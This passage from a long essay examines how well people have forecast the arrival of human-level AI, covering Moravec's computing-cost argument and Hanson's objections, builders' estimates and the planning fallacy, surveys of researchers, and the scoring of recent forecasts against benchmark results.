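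Chess shows what abundant computing can do for one problem. It is less clear that other problems would have responded as well, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a machine can get a long way by searching faster. In the commentary, the physicist Włodzisław Duch noted that Go was already much harder, and everyday thinking harder still. He also recalled the "fifth generation" project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second but produced little.

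The freeze also can't explain the small percentages in Hanson's survey, because the people he asked in 2012 were looking back only to 1992, after the freeze had ended. Moravec could answer that even 1,000 MIPS is a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing power, so progress towards human level should still have looked slight. That answer would reconcile his theory with the survey, but it would also mean that slow progress in those years was hardly evidence against the theory.

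### Hanson's objections

Hanson found Moravec's argument promising enough to consider changing his mind about AI timescales, but in the commentary he asked whose computer determines the pace of progress. He argued that if it is the median researcher's, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would greatly speed up progress. If it is the best computer any researcher has, Moravec needed to show what that computer was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

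Moravec had first-hand experience with the best machines. He had spent a 1992 sabbatical at the company that made the Connection Machine, trying half a dozen ways of fitting a robot mapping program onto 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, when his desktop workstation already gave 20. Real supercomputers were mostly used to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

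He estimated that firing researchers and moving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would give those sites a hundredfold increase in computing power, equal to about seven years of growth, but that the political fallout would cost the field 90 percent of its funding. Hanson replied that by this logic the remaining sites would still have ten times the computing power they had before, equal to a little over three years of growth if power doubles yearly.

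Moravec then wrote down a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. In the model, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Year the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

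Firing 99 percent of the field would bring the date forward by only six years, and only if ten people could make in 14 years all the discoveries that a thousand would have made in 20. Moravec didn't believe they could, because he thought progress depends on trial and error and on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a sensible reply, but in making it he gives up the claim that computing power alone sets the pace. Hanson said that the model lacked what economists call a production function, a rule for how many successful trials a given number of researchers gets from a given amount of computing. Without one, nobody can work out the best mix of people and machines. If adding people never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

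Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. He said that chess, vision, speech and handwriting had all improved with hardware, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computing power. They chose problems that seemed limited by how much a program knows, where there is no particular reason to expect progress to track processor speed. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had worked only on the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of knowledge. When Hanson asked where the knowledge would come from, Moravec granted that more data gathering was needed and hoped that a commercial robot industry would do it.

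Large language models have since settled much of this in Moravec's favour, because they used computing power to extract the knowledge from ordinary text. Neither man had described this method, which did not require the robots.

### What $1,000 buys now

Moravec predicted the price of computing power remarkably well. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). At that rate, $1,000 bought about 90 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 175 trillion on 8-bit ones. Computing power therefore doubled about every 19 months from the 500 MIPS of 1998.

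The match is looser than it looks, because Epoch AI's numbers are theoretical peaks from specification sheets and leave out the rest of the computer. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, cost about $26,000 in 2025, and nobody could buy $1,000 worth of one. These chips are also fast at a narrow range of arithmetic, whereas Moravec was counting the instructions of general-purpose machines. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the gains partly to designs specialised for AI and to new number formats. Moravec had been sceptical of special hardware because, in his experience, ordinary computers had caught up by the time it worked. The strictest version of his forecast, 100 million MIPS in a home computer before 2030, has three years left.

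The premise about money was wrong. Epoch AI estimates that training one model, xAI's Grok 4, cost $490 million. That is almost 25 times the price of the supercomputer that Moravec thought nobody would spare, and it covers only the use of the chips during training. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final training runs of models it released. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

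Moravec had nearly anticipated this. He told Hanson that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would greatly increase the computing its researchers had, "speeding up the work somewhat". By 2026 Microsoft had put more than $100 billion, including operating costs, into its alliance with OpenAI (Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

He also priced the $20 million machine as if it would produce one artificial person, a mistake he could have spotted in 1998. In the same paper, he expected big computers at the factory to train programs that companies would copy into many robots, which would spread the cost. A $490 million training run comes to $490 per copy if a million copies are in use. The copies also earn money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's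 Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Spending also increased computing faster than linearly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in computing used to train leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and the computing that chips deliver per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives roughly fivefold growth. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of it came from spending and one quarter from cheaper computing, which was the only part Moravec extrapolated. If chips keep improving at that pace, someone limited to $20 million would have to wait about eight years to repeat the Grok 4 run, and someone limited to $1,000 about 32 years.

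Companies have not had to cut their research staff to pay for this. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, broke down the cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67 percent and research staff for 29 to 49 percent. That is not far from the even split in Moravec's model, though both amounts are far larger than in his.

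AI has also improved for reasons other than faster hardware. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and attributes it to better algorithms and economic forces as well as to hardware. Both estimates are far higher than better chips alone can explain. Moravec's central claim, that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, now clearly underestimates how quickly the cost of running models falls.

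Moravec's prediction of the 2020s looks good as a forecast of AI itself mainly because two of his errors offset each other. He greatly underestimated how much computing it takes to develop a capable system. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. If one operation counts as one instruction, his brain-equivalent machine would need roughly 160,000 years to do that. His factory computer, which he imagined as perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, would need 160 years. Had he known this and kept his premise about money, he would have named a much later date. But companies spent more than he expected, so capable systems still arrived in the decade he had predicted.

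## Estimating from a project under way, and why insiders misjudge its pace

Someone building an intelligent machine can use the state of the project itself as evidence, which neither Hanson's veterans nor Moravec could do. Builders know which parts work, which are missing and how long the last few took, so they can add up the remaining work much as a contractor does for a house.

### Ten people and one summer

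In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave AI its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to work for two months in the summer of 1956. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. The four proposers expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, though people often retell the project as a plan to solve AI in one summer. One of the four, IBM's Nathaniel Rochester, wanted to make a machine show originality. He thought either of two approaches would probably succeed eventually, but that it wasn't clear "how many years or generations it would take".

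McCarthy and colleagues asked for $13,500, although the items in their budget add up to $13,000. They set aside $550 for contingencies but allowed no spare time. The foundation granted $7,500, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. Fifty years later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy named the smaller grant as one reason the summer fell short. He thought the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and mostly kept to them. They came at different times and never worked as one team. The stars, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, stayed a few days and presented a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy's own ideas about common-sense reasoning were too vague to present, and he needed two more years to turn them into a paper.

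Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to work out why the proposers were so confident. Several had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models and then into working machines, and the new problems looked like the old ones. Computers already did mathematics that took people years to learn, so there was little reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the predictions were wildly inaccurate, yet would have seemed the most reliable available at the time. Calling them wildly inaccurate is a bit harsh, since Newell and Simon's program could pass for a significant advance. But McCarthy admits that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, and in 2006 he was still waiting for the ideas that would bring one.

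### The price of a toddler

Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source AI project OpenCog, has made some of the most detailed estimates of this kind. He used to say that human-level AI was ten years away "if we really, really try", and in 2010 he estimated how much that effort would cost. He had just finished a 900-page book on his design, CogPrime. The first goal was an "AGI toddler", a robot or simulated child that would respond sensibly when someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks.

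Goertzel wanted 33 people: ten to program the AI, five to make the software run well on many machines, ten to handle robotics and the virtual world, five to do support work, and three to run the project. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. Five years would cost $25 million, or about $10 million in a cheaper country with more local staff. He thought the AI toddler might take only three years, or as many as seven or eight. At around the same time, he estimated that human-level AI would take three to ten years with adequate funding. In 2010 he had only the prospect of paying a handful of people for two years.

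Few forecasts specify the target, the team and the price so clearly. The weak point is the five-year duration, which Goertzel introduced as an assumption and then as "my bet", although he had calculated the cost from individual salaries. His own history suggested caution. By his estimate, his colleagues had implemented about 40 percent of the design since 2001, and at that pace the rest would take another thirteen or fourteen years. From 1998 to 2001, his company Webmind had employed 45 people on AI research, more than he was now asking for, and had not produced a toddler-level AI. He valued Webmind for what it had taught him, including what not to do, but did not use it to lengthen his estimate.

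He also wrote that he would consider the work about equally worthwhile if his estimate were off by a factor of five, which would turn three to ten years into fifteen to fifty. This is a reasonable attitude for a researcher, but someone whose decisions don't depend on the date has little reason to estimate it accurately.

By 2018 Goertzel's expected wait had hardly changed. In *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, Robitzski quotes him at a conference in Prague as expecting human-level AI in less than ten years, because the core algorithms already existed and only needed connecting in new ways. In a quick round of guesses, mostly for fun, Goertzel named his sixtieth birthday, 8 December 2026, which is three days away as of 5 December 2026. He joked that he would delay the machine until then for the party. The executives who say that AGI has arrived would accept his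 date, but they mean large language models, which other companies built in a very different way.

The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies, also compared a machine to a toddler in a post about a prediction of human-level AI by 2025. It reasoned that a machine equivalent to a two-year-old "right now" would be equivalent to a sixteen-year-old by 2025. This builder's forecast needs only a starting age, because it assumes that the machine develops by one year every year. But biology sets the pace at which children mature, and software has no such schedule. A program at a two-year-old's level might stay there for decades because its design can't go further, or pass a sixteen-year-old's level within months once somebody gives it more computing power. The post leaves open whether the machine would learn and grow as a child does, though the calculation depends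 on this.

### Why the total comes out too low

Such estimates tend to be too short partly because builders can only count the steps they have thought of. Nobody at Dartmouth had allowed for the grant being halved or for colleagues having other things to do. Builders also overlook technical steps. Goertzel knew that the design contained several research problems, each about the size of a PhD thesis, and trusted his intuition that they were tractable. Problems that appear only when the parts have to work together are harder to count in advance, although he did warn that building 40 percent of a brain would not produce 40 percent of its abilities.

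Even a complete list gives too short a total if each step gets its most likely duration. Suppose a project consists of ten steps, one after another. Each will probably take six months, but has a one-in-five chance of being unexpectedly hard and taking two years. Adding up the likely durations gives five years. The average duration of a step, however, is

*0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 years*

so the project will take eight years on average. The chance that all ten steps go as planned is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The builder's estimate for every single step can be the most likely one, and the total will still usually be wrong in the same direction.

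Research steps can also fail outright. If each of the ten steps has a 5 percent chance of being unsolvable along the chosen route, the chance that the whole route works is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, the project never reaches its goal by that route. A builder who gives a single number of years has usually left these cases out.

Builders are also self-selected, since people who think human-level AI is centuries away seldom spend their careers trying to build it. At the Prague conference, two AI companies, one of them Goertzel's SingularityNET, polled the attendees. Robitzski reports that 37 percent expected human-level AI within ten years and another 28 percent in about twenty, while only 2 percent thought it would never exist. AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning researchers two years earlier, and their median estimate was 40 years. The attendees may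 turn out to be closer to the truth, but their agreement is weak evidence because the conference, like the AGI-09 conference where an earlier survey took place, attracts people who already believe the goal is within reach.

Other technologies show a similar pattern. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used two large surveys about future technology, one German (1993) and one Austrian (1998). Both were Delphi surveys, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The experts also rated their own knowledge of each topic, and those who gave themselves the top rating tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to make a technology work in practice and get people to adopt it. Among these experts, the bias was stronger in those who worked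 in business than in those from universities or public administration.

Many of the dates forecast in the 1998 survey can't have passed by 2002, so "too optimistic" presumably means largely that the top experts were more hopeful than their less specialised colleagues. Tichy thinks the less specialised are nearer the truth and recommends panels that mix both. Heads of AI laboratories are very clear examples of top experts working in business. Some of the dates they forecast have already passed, so those forecasts can be scored directly.

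### Students, theses and worst cases

Selection can't be the whole explanation, because people with no stake in a technology make the same mistake about their own chores. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it in five studies.

For the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

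| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half the students finished by their own worst-case date. The averages also understate how long the students took, because they leave out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

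Buehler and colleagues ran a second study to check whether the students had only wanted to sound diligent. They asked 104 students to name tasks they intended to finish within a week, some for university and some at home, such as fixing a bicycle. Telling some of the students that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions made no difference. The university tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8. The students had been 74 percent sure of meeting their predictions, but did so 37 percent of the time.

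In the third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 7 percent were about past experience. When Buehler and colleagues asked why earlier predictions had failed, the students tended to blame outside events specific to that occasion. Someone who blames a late essay on a broken computer has no reason to expect the next essay to be late. Goertzel's account of Webmind as a project that had been well funded only briefly can be read the same way, though it may also be correct.

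The bias disappeared in the fourth study when students had to connect their past experience to the prediction they were about to make, so people often have the information they need. Researchers trying to build human-level AI don't have it in the same form, because they have never finished such a project, while a student has handed in dozens of essays.

Deadlines are another difference. In the second study, the day students finished a university task correlated strongly with the deadline (0.82). People finish later than they predicted but usually meet the teacher's deadline. AI research has no such deadline, so it is more like the theses, which had none either. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites evidence that people underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks will take, so the effect isn't limited to students either.

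### Misjudging one's own speed

The students were wrong about the future, but people can also be wrong about how fast a project is going now, which a builder's forecast depends on. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a randomized trial at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

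Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent. After the study, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

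The trial is weak evidence about today's AI tools. The programmers used systems from the first half of 2025, on code that they knew extremely well and the AI didn't. Becker and colleagues expected better tools to reverse the result, which had probably happened by 2026. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the first group and 4 percent less for the second, although both margins of uncertainty included no effect.

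METR considers these new figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those in the study held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

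The slowdown therefore no longer describes programming with AI. The gap between how much time people thought they saved and how much they actually saved is harder to dismiss, and nobody seems to have measured it properly for the newer tools. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI was helping them. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for a small set of data.

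Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the people, the work and the question were different, but they are a reason for caution about the newer answers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, much as students in Buehler's fourth study did once they had to take their past into account.

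Many forecasts now assume that AI is speeding up AI research, so their dates depend on the size of the speedup. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at the old pace. It would take a little over three years if divided by the threefold gain in speed, and between five and seven if divided by the gains in value. The same people reported both kinds of gain in the same survey, and METR suspects that even the lower gains are too high.

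### Multiplying by the usual overrun

The standard remedy is to take the outside view. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the subject, recommends asking an experienced outsider, who will give an answer that "sounds hideously long" and is right. As a calculation,

*corrected time = own estimate × (time taken by similar projects ÷ time predicted for them)*

The theses took 1.64 times as long as predicted, 55.5 days instead of 33.9. Multiplying the five years for Goertzel's toddler by 1.64 gives about eight years from the day the money arrives. The same calculation can be done with some famous construction projects that Buehler and colleagues also describe.

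| Similar project | Predicted | Taken | Ratio | Goertzel's five years become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's transcontinental railway | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 | 7 years |
| Student theses | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 | 8 years |
| Sydney Opera House | 6 years | 16 years | 2.7 | 13 years |
| Roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium | 7 years | 20 years | 2.9 | 14 years |

The answer doubles depending on which row the forecaster picks, and the method gives no way to decide whether building a thinking machine is more like writing a thesis or building an opera house. The buildings are also a poor sample, because Buehler and colleagues chose them for their notoriety.

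A bigger problem is that the table includes only finished projects. The correction in *Planning Fallacy* is meant for work that broadly resembles a class of past projects, and the obvious class here is earlier attempts to build human-level AI. None of those attempts, from Dartmouth to Webmind, reached the goal, so none has a ratio. We can put only a lower bound on each overrun, and that bound rose every year until people gave up. Even if today's language models count as human-level by somebody's definition, they are a single success, and nobody set a schedule at the outset that we could compare with the result.

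Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need mostly hard work from those that need new ideas. Managers can often estimate the first kind quite well, at least when they aren't involved in the project themselves. As an example of the second kind, they ask how anyone would predict when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved. This conjecture about prime numbers had gone unproved for about 150 years when they wrote, and multiplying a work plan by its usual overrun doesn't help with a problem like that. The construction ratios come from projects such as railways, which are mostly hard work, so they are relevant to human-level AI only if it is mostly hard work too. Goertzel believed in 2018 that it was, because the algorithms existed, while McCarthy thought in 2006 that it still needed new ideas.

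Correcting for optimism can also go too far. In Buehler's fifth study, students who predicted when somebody else would finish a task expected it to take longer than it did. The veterans in Hanson's survey likewise predicted human-level language processing many decades too late. An outsider who doubles every time estimate an AI company gives will sometimes double one that was about right, particularly if the company's budget has grown since it made the plan.

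Builders are much better at judging which tasks will take longer than others than at judging how long each will take. The students' predictions were far too short, but they had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so those who expected to take longest generally did. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI helped them, but their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. So it makes sense to ask the people building a system which missing ability will hold it up longest, and to be much more sceptical of their estimates of how many years it will take.

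## Checking dates against the record of past forecasts

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, so there are plenty of old predictions to check. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

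To compare the forecasts, Armstrong turned each one into a single year. He took the middle when someone gave a range, and the stated year when someone gave it a 50 percent chance. A few people had given dates only for superintelligence or for some partial form of AI, and he left those dates uncorrected because the two kinds were about equally common. Phrases like "within thirty years" can mean a range or an end date, so he decided case by case.

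The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. They had expected this, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who makes this kind of prediction may wait decades to find out.

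They also found little support for the old joke that AI researchers expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

### The column that didn't mean "expert"

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published spreadsheet had no column sorting people into the two groups. It did have eight columns recording how each person had reached the prediction, one of them labelled "expert authority". That column seems to have marked experts who gave no reasons, along with laypeople who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions carried the label, and Sotala agreed that it must have been mistaken for a list of experts.

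The supposed non-experts therefore included many experts who had given reasons. Moravec and I. J. Good appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had explained the prediction in question. Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert. Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the kind of person who made them, and Grace published the result.

| Who predicted | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
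|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the groups differ considerably. People trying to build general AI are the most hopeful, as one would expect, since optimists are more likely to choose that career. Other AI researchers are much more cautious. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much. The predicted dates are still spread very widely, and they still cluster, though less strongly than before.

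The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years away is weak evidence that any particular date is wrong, though people often cite it as proof that forecasters pick a date far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. A 2008 prediction of AI in 15 to 25 years means AI between 2023 and 2033, and as of 2026 that could still be right. The cluster discredits the forecasts only if people name the same distance whatever year it is, because then their answers don't depend on progress.

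### How often other technologies arrived on time

We need many forecasts whose dates have passed to calculate an error rate, because ninety-five guesses about a single event can't give us one. Most of the forecasts we can check this way are about other technologies.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely before 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists reviewed the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) and judged fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely. The panel rated about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but no more than 50 percent in any of the other eight fields.

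Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, each for an event at least ten years away, and established what had happened in 435 cases. A forecast normally counted as a success if the error in its timing was at most 30 percent of the predicted wait, so an event forecast for ten years ahead could arrive up to three years early or late. By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 percent) succeeded. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37 percent.

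The success rate was nearly the same for forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. This doesn't mean that distant dates are as precise as near ones, because the test allows an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length, which is nine years in either direction for a thirty-year forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for its occupational milestone is 24 years away, so it would pass if the milestone came between 2043 and 2057. If it is as reliable as the average past forecast, it has about a one-in-three chance of passing.

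Mullins also compared methods and found that extrapolating a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time and asking experts only 16 percent. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so the comparison is not a strong argument for trend lines.

That study had some odd entries, including a forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, when they had already had the bazooka in 1942. The three documents that relied on measured trends had success rates of 68, 43 and 20 percent, so the choice of document may well matter more than the method.

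*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same firm, included shorter-range forecasts, and these did turn out more accurate. Quantitative methods were again the best for predicting when something would happen. The events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen at all, which suggests trusting researchers more on whether a machine is possible than on the year it will arrive. In both studies, events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later. The planning fallacy concerns people's estimates for their own tasks, and these studies don't support adding years to every technology forecast to correct for it.

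Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't say why. Albright raises the possibility that steady trends such as Moore's law make computing easier to predict, and Moravec's success in forecasting the price of computing fits this. But a steady trend in computing doesn't make it equally easy to predict what programs can do with it. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

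### The same questions, six years later

AI Impacts' surveys allow a direct test of whether researchers predict the same number of years no matter when they are asked. Its 2016 survey asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked the answers after ChatGPT came out and found them remarkably good. The median dates were too early for six milestones, too late for six, and exactly right for the essay.

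The 2022 survey put the same questions to a mostly new group, and this time the researchers' dates were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10 percent chance that it would happen so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, the researchers expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

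Between the surveys, the predicted dates for the milestones moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years if researchers always predicted that a milestone was the same number of years away, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind for each one. So the 2016 group may have looked good partly because the number of years researchers usually predict happened to be about right that year.

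The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. Students and programmers, by contrast, could tell quite well which of their own tasks would take longest.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The earlier surveys had given 2061, 2059 and 2047, so here researchers did respond to progress. They gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which leaves the strange gap between tasks and occupations at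 56 years.

The same researchers were asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median forecast as about 2054, almost thirty years away. In September 2026, 21 months after the forecast, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

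VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 survey put such a solution 27 years away, around 2050. A year later, although the event was much closer than anyone thought, the median forecast had moved about four years further into the future. It is also hard to see why machines would be better than people at every task in 2042 but need another twelve years for this one. Respondents seem to have answered the two questions separately, though the answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could surpass every mathematician and still be stuck on these problems.

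Other forecasters were more accurate, but still not very accurate. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study that repeatedly asks the same people for forecasts, gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A solution in 2026 is compatible with that forecast, though few of those experts can have expected one so soon. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and joined the panel in August 2025, had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

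### Eighteen months of being too slow

Todd found the same error in most of the forecasts he scored, which makes it less likely that the error on one famous problem was a fluke. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
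| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. That date was more than three years too late, yet his forecast was more optimistic than most. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better.

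Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated scores as if they rose in a straight line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. Xu and Shulman's investor made the same mistake by counting dollars instead of powers of ten.

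Forecasts over a single year have been better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, which helped some respondents. Still, the survey's median for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026.

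An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of papers. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who said AI would get much better very fast were correct, but that the transformation of the world many of them also predicted hasn't arrived. The recent record is therefore a reason to move the forecast date for a capability earlier, but a much weaker reason to do the same for mass unemployment.

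A few forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario from early 2025 in which AI automates coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of its pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By July, new data had raised this to about 75 percent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent, citing *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

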